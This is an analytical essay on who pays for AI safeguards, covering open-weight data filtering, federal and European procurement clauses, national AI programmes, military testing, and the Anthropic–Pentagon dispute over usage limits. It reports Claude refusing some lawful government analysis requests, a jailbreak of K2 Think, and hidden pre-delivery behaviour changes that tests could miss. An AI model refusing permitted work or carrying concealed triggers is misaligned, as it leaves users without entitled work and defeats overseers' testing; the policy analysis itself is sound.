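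Users do not seem to have avoided models whose documents left out safeguards. The document for DeepSeek's R1 mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard that Casper and colleagues looked for, yet DeepSeek was the most used open-weight developer on OpenRouter, with 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025. OpenAI's open models had 1.65 trillion, but they were available for only the last four months of that year.

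### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also avoid teaching the model dangerous things. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents, and the strictest version of the filter discarded them all. Another version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in the data for the final stage of training, and kept those classified as harmless.

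The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing material, more than ten times as much as earlier methods could resist. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. Casper and colleagues think that filtering works for whole areas of science but poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness. Nobody yet knows how well it would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

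OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Halving the data still leaves a model plenty to learn from, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, but it shows that a mild version of the method may have no effect.

Filtering training data avoids the problem that makes refusals unpopular, because most customers will never notice that a model lacks information about pathogens. The loss of usefulness to buyers is close to zero outside biology and medicine, so cheaper filtering methods can make a real difference to whether developers adopt them. If outside researchers supply a tested filter, a developer would spend very little, and even a modest fear of scandal could be enough to persuade it to use the filter.

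Most of those researchers do not work for companies that sell models. *Deep Ignorance* came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Casper and colleagues, several of whom work at the same institutions, write that private developers' incentives to build robust safeguards for open models are "currently limited". Researchers have an interest in saying their field needs support, but the ten developers' documents are consistent with the claim about incentives.

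### Whether openness itself makes AI safer

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing them is itself a safety measure, partly because outsiders can inspect the model. When DeepSeek released R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the best available without asking the company. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that developers of closed models also often adopt techniques and safeguards first developed on open ones.

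Inspecting weights is harder than reading ordinary software, however, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers. Researchers have to test its behaviour or study its internal activity. If they find a flaw, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who already have the old one may keep it, so inspection improves future models more reliably than it protects people from existing ones.

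The other argument is resilience. If many people hold copies, no company can cut off a hospital's AI or quietly change how it behaves. Some states also choose open weights for independence. But suppliers can't cut off criminals either. According to the update to the safety report, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

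How much risk open-weight models add depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas in April 2026. It found the model about eight months behind the leading American ones, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Digital Today reports that the model performed at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

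If that gap persists, the safeguards on a closed model keep a new capability from criminals for less than a year before an open model offers something similar. The delay still gives companies time to use closed models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software, security researchers told NPR.

Government tests can also reveal properties of a model that buyers would struggle to detect. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese. A company that tested it only in English could miss this and pass the censorship on to its Chinese-speaking customers.

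Moonshot's next major release, Kimi K3, set off a wider argument. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, its strong coding ability, low cost and few guardrails pleased technologists and alarmed national security officials. While the US government considered restrictions, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that excellent open models should be used, which would also increase his company's chip sales.

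Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. Between those dates, the British and American institutes UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking abilities, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release because a developer can still change its plans before the weights are out. A worrying result found after the weights were public could only have served as a warning.

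## Civil governments: purchasing rules and national AI programmes

The institutes that tested Kimi K3 could warn the public about a model, but most government departments deal with AI as buyers. A bank whose assistant gives bad answers may lose customers, so it bears part of the harm, but taxpayers can't move to another tax authority. A finance ministry with a bad assistant may still face complaints, lawsuits or an embarrassing audit, but b, the buyer's share of the harm, will usually be lower than for a company. Public purchasing rules partly make up for this by telling officials to ask for properties they might not otherwise pay for.

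### How an American agency buys an assistant

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set the basic American rules in two memoranda issued on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) covers how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) covers how they buy it.

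If the American tax agency used AI to choose which tax returns to audit, the system would probably count as "high-impact" under M-25-21, meaning that its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The agency would have to test the system in advance, assess its likely effects and keep monitoring it. According to National Law Review, agencies must also train the people who oversee such systems, let affected people appeal, and stop using a system that falls short. An agency can waive the requirements for itself, but it must report each waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

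M-25-22, which covers contracts, directs agencies to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without permission, to favour American AI, and to avoid depending on a single supplier.

The agency also needs to know that the service is secure. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing its own. An independent assessor tests the service against a standard list of controls, more than 300 of them at the moderate level, and the supplier must then keep reporting weaknesses. Like a SOC 2 report, a FedRAMP authorisation covers matters such as encryption and access, but does not limit how often the assistant may misstate a tax rule.

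Price was hardly an obstacle at first. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their assistants for $1 for a year, and Google asked for 47 cents. The developers were subsidising their products to win customers, so we can't tell from these prices how much agencies would pay for safety. But the offers do make agencies more likely to become dependent on the products. At a hypothetical later price of $20 per user per month, an agency with 50,000 users would owe $12 million a year, and by then its staff would have built their work around the product.

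### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

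OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, turned the order into purchasing instructions that December. An agency must ask the supplier for its usage policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. It may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the kinds of output that filters block, the results of bias tests, and any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. The contract should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

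Federal agencies thus have to request safety documents that corporate buyers may or may not read. But suppliers write these documents, and Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

One test that OMB mentions uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then check whether both are equally thorough. If an agency tried 200 pairs and found unequal treatment in 12, nine of them favouring the left, this would be weak evidence of bias, because a model with no political lean would produce a split at least that lopsided about 15% of the time. With 1,000 pairs and a split of 45 to 15, the imbalance would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

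Testing more pairs cannot show whether the pairs are fair. Whoever writes them has to decide which positions deserve equal treatment, and officials appointed by different presidents would decide differently. Observability is therefore low even for a buyer with plenty of money for testing, because the buyer has not settled what to measure.

### The draft that banned refusals

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many agencies buy through. In March 2026, soon after all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's products, it released a draft clause for AI purchases (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred the system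 from refusing requests because of its supplier's policies, and required contractors to use only American AI.

The draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, so trained refusals would probably have remained. Suppliers would have had to remove the usage policy and any filters that enforced it, which are the safeguards a developer can most easily adjust for one customer. The government thus had a negative willingness to pay for these safeguards, although the same draft required suppliers to report any change that weakened safety guardrails.

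Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026) expressed "grave concerns" about the terms, including the licence. GSA published a second draft in June that pulled back from the licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). After more comments, GSA issued the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19.

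Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and handles government data directly. The supplier cannot train on that data without permission, and generally has to keep it on agreed premises or on services with FedRAMP authorisation. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that the supplier also cannot sell the data or use it for advertising.

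The clause also requires a means of human oversight. When the system reasons in steps or acts as an agent, the agency must be able to read a summary of the recorded steps in an audit trail. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, this requirement doesn't cover an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. For example, a tax official could find out which documents an AI assistant consulted before it flagged a return, but might not learn why it flagged that return.

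Agencies also get the advance notice that banks have trouble obtaining. A supplier must give 30 days' warning before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It has seven days to report a change that materially weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The weakness of these terms is that the contractor is often not the developer. A reseller remains responsible under the clause but can only pass on what the developer tells it.

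The neutrality requirement shrank the most. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers now have to use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government can still run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people will disagree about what that phrase covers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final text much less open to political abuse than the drafts, but warns that an official could still use the wording to put pressure on a supplier (both in Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

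According to Mondaq, the clause still overrides a supplier's commercial terms when they conflict. Those terms include usage policies, so a developer that insists on a limit would be wise to have it written into the contract. Suppliers must also disclose whether they have modified a model to meet a foreign government's requirements. A developer that adds a safeguard to satisfy European regulators may therefore have to disclose it to US officials, who could see it as a sign of caution or of foreign influence.

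### Executive Order 14434

The day after GSA issued the clause, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order changes no statute, places no duties on private parties and carries no penalties. Existing contracts keep their wording. For now both terms have the same legal meaning, so suppliers mainly need to use both when searching for government tenders.

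The order could matter more later because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition of AI. If Congress adopted one that covered only very advanced systems, existing laws might no longer apply to a simple program for sorting benefit claims.

A second order signed that day affects the public more directly. It creates America.gov, a website where people will be able to ask questions in plain language and, in some cases, complete government transactions. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* (2026), GSA will run the site, which will cover federal services with more than 100,000 users a year. A wrong answer about a deadline could cause someone to lose a benefit, with no loss to the agency. OMB lets agencies decide whether to ask for more documents when a model deals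 with the public.

### European clauses and British advice

In March 2025 a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for buying AI. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who receives welfare benefits, and a light version covers other systems. Under the full version the supplier must manage risks throughout the system's life, show that its training data is suitable, provide automatic logs and human oversight, and meet accuracy levels that the parties set in an annex. The supplier must also help the buyer explain individual decisions to the people affected, which the American clause does not require.

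Public bodies can choose whether to use the European clauses. A large city may be able to insist on them, but a small town that wants a popular chatbot may have to accept the supplier's standard contract.

Britain relies more on advice to officials. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles, including meaningful human control and early involvement of purchasing staff. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts with people directly. The requirement applies to the department, so the supplier's role is only to provide the information it needs.

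| Property | Where it is a condition or a duty | How anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure servers and accounts | US (FedRAMP) | Independent assessment and continued reporting |
| No training on government data | US, EU clauses | Contract terms and audits |
| Accuracy and neutrality | US | Suppliers' documents, staff complaints and government tests |
| Stated accuracy for high-risk uses | EU clauses | Tests against the levels in the annex |
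| Human oversight and logs | US, EU clauses | Inspection of the records |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | US | Mostly the supplier's own report |
| Export of data to a rival service | US | A trial export |
| Explanation of individual decisions | EU clauses | A request from the person affected |
| Public record of the tool | UK, and US lists of AI uses | Anyone can read it |

Few of these properties would reach other customers. Security and logs are part of the service rather than the model, and neutrality tests could affect the base model only if the developer chose to retrain it for everyone. None of the conditions requires testing whether the model would help a criminal.

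### What states fear from foreign AI

Some governments doubt that any contract with a foreign supplier can protect them. They turn to sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state builds, hosts or controls to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

One fear is that American authorities could obtain other governments' data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets them demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. Renting servers in Paris from an American company therefore solves only part of the problem.

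Governments also worry about losing the service. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but European officials took the episode as a warning. Like a firm, a ministry can protect itself from this by holding a model's weights, at least until the model becomes outdated.

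Language and values are harder to secure. A model trained mostly on English text may write clumsy Romansh, a Swiss national language with only tens of thousands of speakers. Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship in Chinese shows how a model can still apply its home country's rules when it is used abroad. Further training on local text can improve the language, but it gives less assurance about values because the people who adapt a model usually don't know everything the original developer trained into it. Training a model from scratch removes that doubt but costs the most.

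### Four national programmes

Switzerland went furthest in making its model open. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. They trained it on a public supercomputer with text in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and published the weights, the training code and the methods for rebuilding the training data. Apertus therefore comes close to the GSA clause's definition of a "fully open model", a category that *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* distinguishes from models released with only their weights.

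The Swiss team also published tests for toxic, biased and harmful answers. Because the model may have memorised personal information, the team promised a regularly updated filter and advised users to download it every six months. This safeguard depends on the deployer. A hospital might download the filter because it could be liable for a leak, but nobody can make a hobbyist do so.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five groups, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage, to compete to build national models with government help. They were to aim for 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and the ministry planned to eliminate contestants about every six months. In January 2026 it removed NC AI and Naver Cloud. Naver had used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the requirement that models be independently built.

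The ministry's scoring gave 40 points to benchmark tests, 35 to expert judgment and 25 to users' assessments. Safety was not a separate category, whereas a foreign component was enough to disqualify a contestant. LG still tested the safety of its model, K-EXAONE, and included a category for Korean sensitivities. A national programme can thus widen the meaning of safety beyond preventing injury or fraud to include avoiding answers that might offend the nation.

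The United Arab Emirates first adapted another developer's model. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, which they built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They published a safety score of 0.75 out of 1, the average of 0.83 for refusing dangerous requests, 0.89 for staying safe over a conversation, 0.72 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection. Within hours of the release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI reported a jailbreak that exploited the model's visible reasoning. In January 2026 the university released a successor built on the university's own base model.

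OpenAI sells AI services to foreign governments while keeping control of the model. Its OpenAI for Countries programme, launched in May 2025, offers help building data centres, as well as a version of ChatGPT adapted to local language and culture. That September OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public employees planned for 2026. It was to run in German data centres operated by an SAP subsidiary, Delos Cloud, on Microsoft's cloud technology.

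| Programme | What the state or its institutions control | What still comes from abroad | Published safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Training, weights and hosting | Chips | Toxicity, bias and harmful requests |
| South Korea | Choice of firms, rules and funding | Chips | Left to the firms, with no separate safety score in the first contest |
| K2 Think, first version | Adaptation, weights and hosting | Chips and base model | Four areas, average 0.75 |
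| OpenAI for Germany | Location and operation of the service | Chips, model and cloud software | OpenAI's general system cards |

The programme with the least national control has the most extensive tests of dangerous capabilities, because it uses OpenAI's leading models, which OpenAI tests for help with biological weapons and hacking before selling them. Other national programmes test less partly because they have less need to, since a 70-billion-parameter model well behind the leaders gives a criminal little that other open models don't already offer. If these programmes catch up, they will need similar tests, and a ministry that has promised voters a national champion may not be eager to pay for results that could delay it.

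### When state control makes AI safer

Control over AI models helps states most against the dangers that led them to seek it. A ministry that runs a model's weights itself gains the same confidentiality and continuity that firms seek from open-weight models.

Control may also reduce accuracy. Suppose a tax office answers 2 million questions a year, and a foreign assistant gives a seriously wrong answer 1% of the time and a national one 3%. Choosing the national assistant would then mean 40,000 more seriously wrong answers a year. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that the foreign supplier cuts off the service for three months, leaving 500,000 questions unanswered. The expected loss is 10,000 answers a year, a quarter of the number of extra wrong answers from the national assistant. With these invented figures, the office would do better to use the foreign assistant and keep the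 national one as a backup. During a cut-off, the backup would give 10,000 extra wrong answers, or an average of 200 a year given the 2% chance.

The calculation would change if the records were so sensitive that one foreign disclosure mattered more than thousands of wrong answers, or if the national model were nearly as accurate. But a government that assumes a sovereign model is safe will not do the calculation. The state may also be a poor judge of its own product. South Korea's science ministry, for example, funds and selects the national models and is also the main ministry responsible for the country's AI law.

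### Who protects citizens from the buyer

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk model that treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The government resigned over this in January 2021. The tax authority controlled the system and its data, so sovereignty would not have helped those families. They needed someone who could overrule the authority, and journalists, lawyers and members of parliament took years to expose what had happened.

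Purchasing rules give citizens some protection through appeals, public lists and explanations of decisions. In the United States, most of this protection comes from memoranda that the next administration can withdraw, and agencies can grant themselves waivers. Courts and data protection authorities are harder to override, but they usually act only after harm has occurred and someone has complained. People can't complain about a model choosing their tax return for an audit if they never learn that it did.

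A foreign supplier can sometimes protect citizens as well. If its usage policy forbids tracking political opponents, a ministry that wants to track them has to find another tool. This protection is unreliable because the company can change its policy or decide that the contract is worth more, and its managers are unelected. But a state that owns its model doesn't face even this obstacle. The refusal rule in GSA's first draft would have largely removed it for rented models too.

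Outside inspection can replace some of what is lost. Anyone can download Apertus and check whether it treats Swiss political parties alike, without permission from the government or the universities. They would still need to know what instructions a particular office had added and how its staff used the answers, so a ministry would have to publish both.

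## Military buyers and mission assurance

Soldiers who rely on software to tell enemy vehicles from their own may die if it fails, whereas a tax office loses little when its assistant gives a wrong answer. An armed force bears more of the harm from an unreliable product than most public buyers do. It can also test more thoroughly, because it has firing ranges, classified data and specialists in attacking its own equipment. For failures that endanger a mission, b and o are both high. But b is much lower when an armed force's AI harms foreign civilians or citizens under surveillance.

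### What an armed force tests

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office divides the testing of an AI system, such as software that spots armoured vehicles in drone video, into four stages. Testers first run the model alone, on labelled video that was not used in training. They then connect it to the real cameras and radios. Next they study how operators use it, since an operator who accepts every alert can make a good model dangerous. Finally, a military unit tries it in realistic conditions. A Pentagon manual from December 2024 covers this last stage for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

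Average accuracy matters less to military buyers than to hospitals, because the enemy wants the software to fail. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will drape vehicles in netting, build plywood decoys or try to corrupt the training data. Testing on random samples shows little about how the software handles these tactics, so armed forces also pay teams to attack it.

A model that fails predictably can be more useful than one that fails less often. Suppose one model misses vehicles in 10% of missions, always in fog, and another misses them in 5% of missions for no reason anyone can find. A commander may well prefer the first and send scouts in fog. Traceability also matters because, if a unit strikes the wrong vehicle, investigators need the video, the model version, the alert and the name of whoever approved the strike.

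An armed force also wants the system to work without its supplier. Suppose a drone relies on a large model in a distant data centre that identifies vehicles correctly 98% of the time, but jamming cuts the link 10% of the time. The drone is then right about 88% of the time. A smaller model on board that is right 95% of the time does better unless the link works at least 97% of the time.

Allies have the same worry about whole countries. In November 2026 Poland signed a five-year deal, worth about $300 million, for Maven Smart System, a battlefield analysis platform from the American company Palantir. The Polish defence minister said his forces would keep the servers, the data and "all the keys", according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Nobody has independently confirmed this. As the newsletter points out, keeping the servers in Poland doesn't settle who updates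 the software or what Poland would do if it wanted to stop using it.

### Rules for weapons that choose their own targets

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, updated in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean choosing the area and type of target in advance rather than approving each shot.

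Senior officials must review most of these weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Exempt weapons include supervised ones that defend ships or bases against sudden missile attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent. Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must test again if its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning.

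The weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it has to break off the engagement or ask the operator for input. The Pentagon thus requires a kind of refusal in its own weapons, but it objects to refusals that a supplier chose and the commander didn't expect.

Britain's equivalent, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, is broader. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024, and it applies to all military AI, from maintenance software to weapons. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the most serious ones upwards. In both countries, the government makes the final decision about use, and the supplier provides the product and evidence about it.

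### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for his department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. He ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than deploying imperfectly aligned AI.

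Thirty days is enough for some tests. If specialists need ten minutes to judge each answer from an office assistant, three people can check about 3,000 answers in a month. Field trials take longer, because a unit has to train with the system and another group has to act as the enemy. In May 2025 Hegseth had also cut the office that independently oversees operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous government staff. The cut weakened the office best placed to check robustness, even if the department cares a great deal about it.

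### Anthropic's two limits

The any-lawful-use rule conflicted with Anthropic's usage policy. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

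In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

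Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not give way by 5 p.m. on February 27, and said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later noted that the two threats were contradictory, since using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

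Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, all work for the American military. Read literally, the order would have cut off those sales. More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

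### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth made the designation official in early March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, which it did on March 9. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had given the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the department would be running a "black box" controlled by a hostile party, and that the company had been fighting its case in the press.

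The court record in California did not support the claim that Anthropic could control Claude remotely. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a Claude Gov model after delivering it. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before using. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, which left them arguing that Anthropic itself was untrustworthy.

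Lin struck down the designation on August 27. The law at issue in her court, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and she found no evidence of that. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had denied the company a fair hearing. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here". The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage American weapons. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes.

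The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing financial harm to one company against interference in military purchasing during a war. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

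This statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work as needed. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse some tasks. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a conservative commentary, Katsas did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law did not require bad intent. The court also cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thus treated a possible refusal as an operational risk in itself.

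Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Rao had questioned whether the court could legally second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
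| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Bad motive needed | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Free speech claim | Upheld, as retaliation for criticism | Rejected, because Anthropic had refused contract terms |
| Result | Designation struck down, August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1, September 25 |

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days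 later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### When a refusal counts as a malfunction

Michael's argument and the D.C. Circuit's ruling both conflate the supplier's contract with the model's training, either of which can stop a model from being used. The usage policy could not have made Claude Gov fail during an operation, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. An officer who ignored the policy would have broken a contract, but the software would have kept running.

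Trained refusals can interrupt an operation. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), another conservative commentary, reports that the appeal record describes Claude declining some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. An analyst who needs a summary of an intercepted death threat has good reason to call a refusal a defect. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals because it was using the wrong product, the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

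Refusals of this kind are easy to measure before deployment. By the rule of three, a model that refuses none of 3,000 realistic, lawful requests probably refuses fewer than one in a thousand. An intelligence unit that sends 5,000 requests a day might still get up to five refusals a day. Its staff could write the refused summaries by hand, but doing the work by hand would not be acceptable in missile defence.

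Government lawyers also argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behaviour before delivery. Testing is much less likely to detect a hidden change like this, because a model that behaved normally except under one rare condition would pass all 3,000 tests unless a tester happened to create that condition. The concern is a good reason to inspect how suppliers train their models, but because it applies to every developer, it is a poor reason to single out Anthropic, which published its limits.

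### Why commanders reject a supplier's veto

Commanders plan on the assumption that equipment will meet its specification. Michael stated in the California case that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 4, 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility rather than a demand to approve operations. Either way, an officer with four minutes to respond to incoming missiles does not have time to call the company for an exception.

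Someone also has to interpret a supplier's limits. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans leaves open whether analysts may search foreign messages that contain thousands of American names. If the supplier has a say in the interpretation, lawyers whom voters cannot remove help decide what the armed forces may do. Congress, the courts and the military's own lawyers already set limits. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons without human involvement or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal.

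Limits set by suppliers would also accumulate. If a weapon contained software from 30 suppliers and each set two limits, a commander would have to check 60 clauses, some of them inconsistent with each other. Anthropic's policy may be sensible, but the next supplier might object to a particular war or ally, and a government that had accepted one company's limits would find it hard to reject another's.

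### Why a supplier may say what its product is not for

Manufacturers routinely set limits on how their products are used. An aircraft maker specifies a maximum take-off weight, and a medical device company specifies which patients its evidence covers. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was similar, since it rested on the company's testing of Claude. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires proof that a weapon is reliable before it goes into service, which should have kept an unreliable model out.

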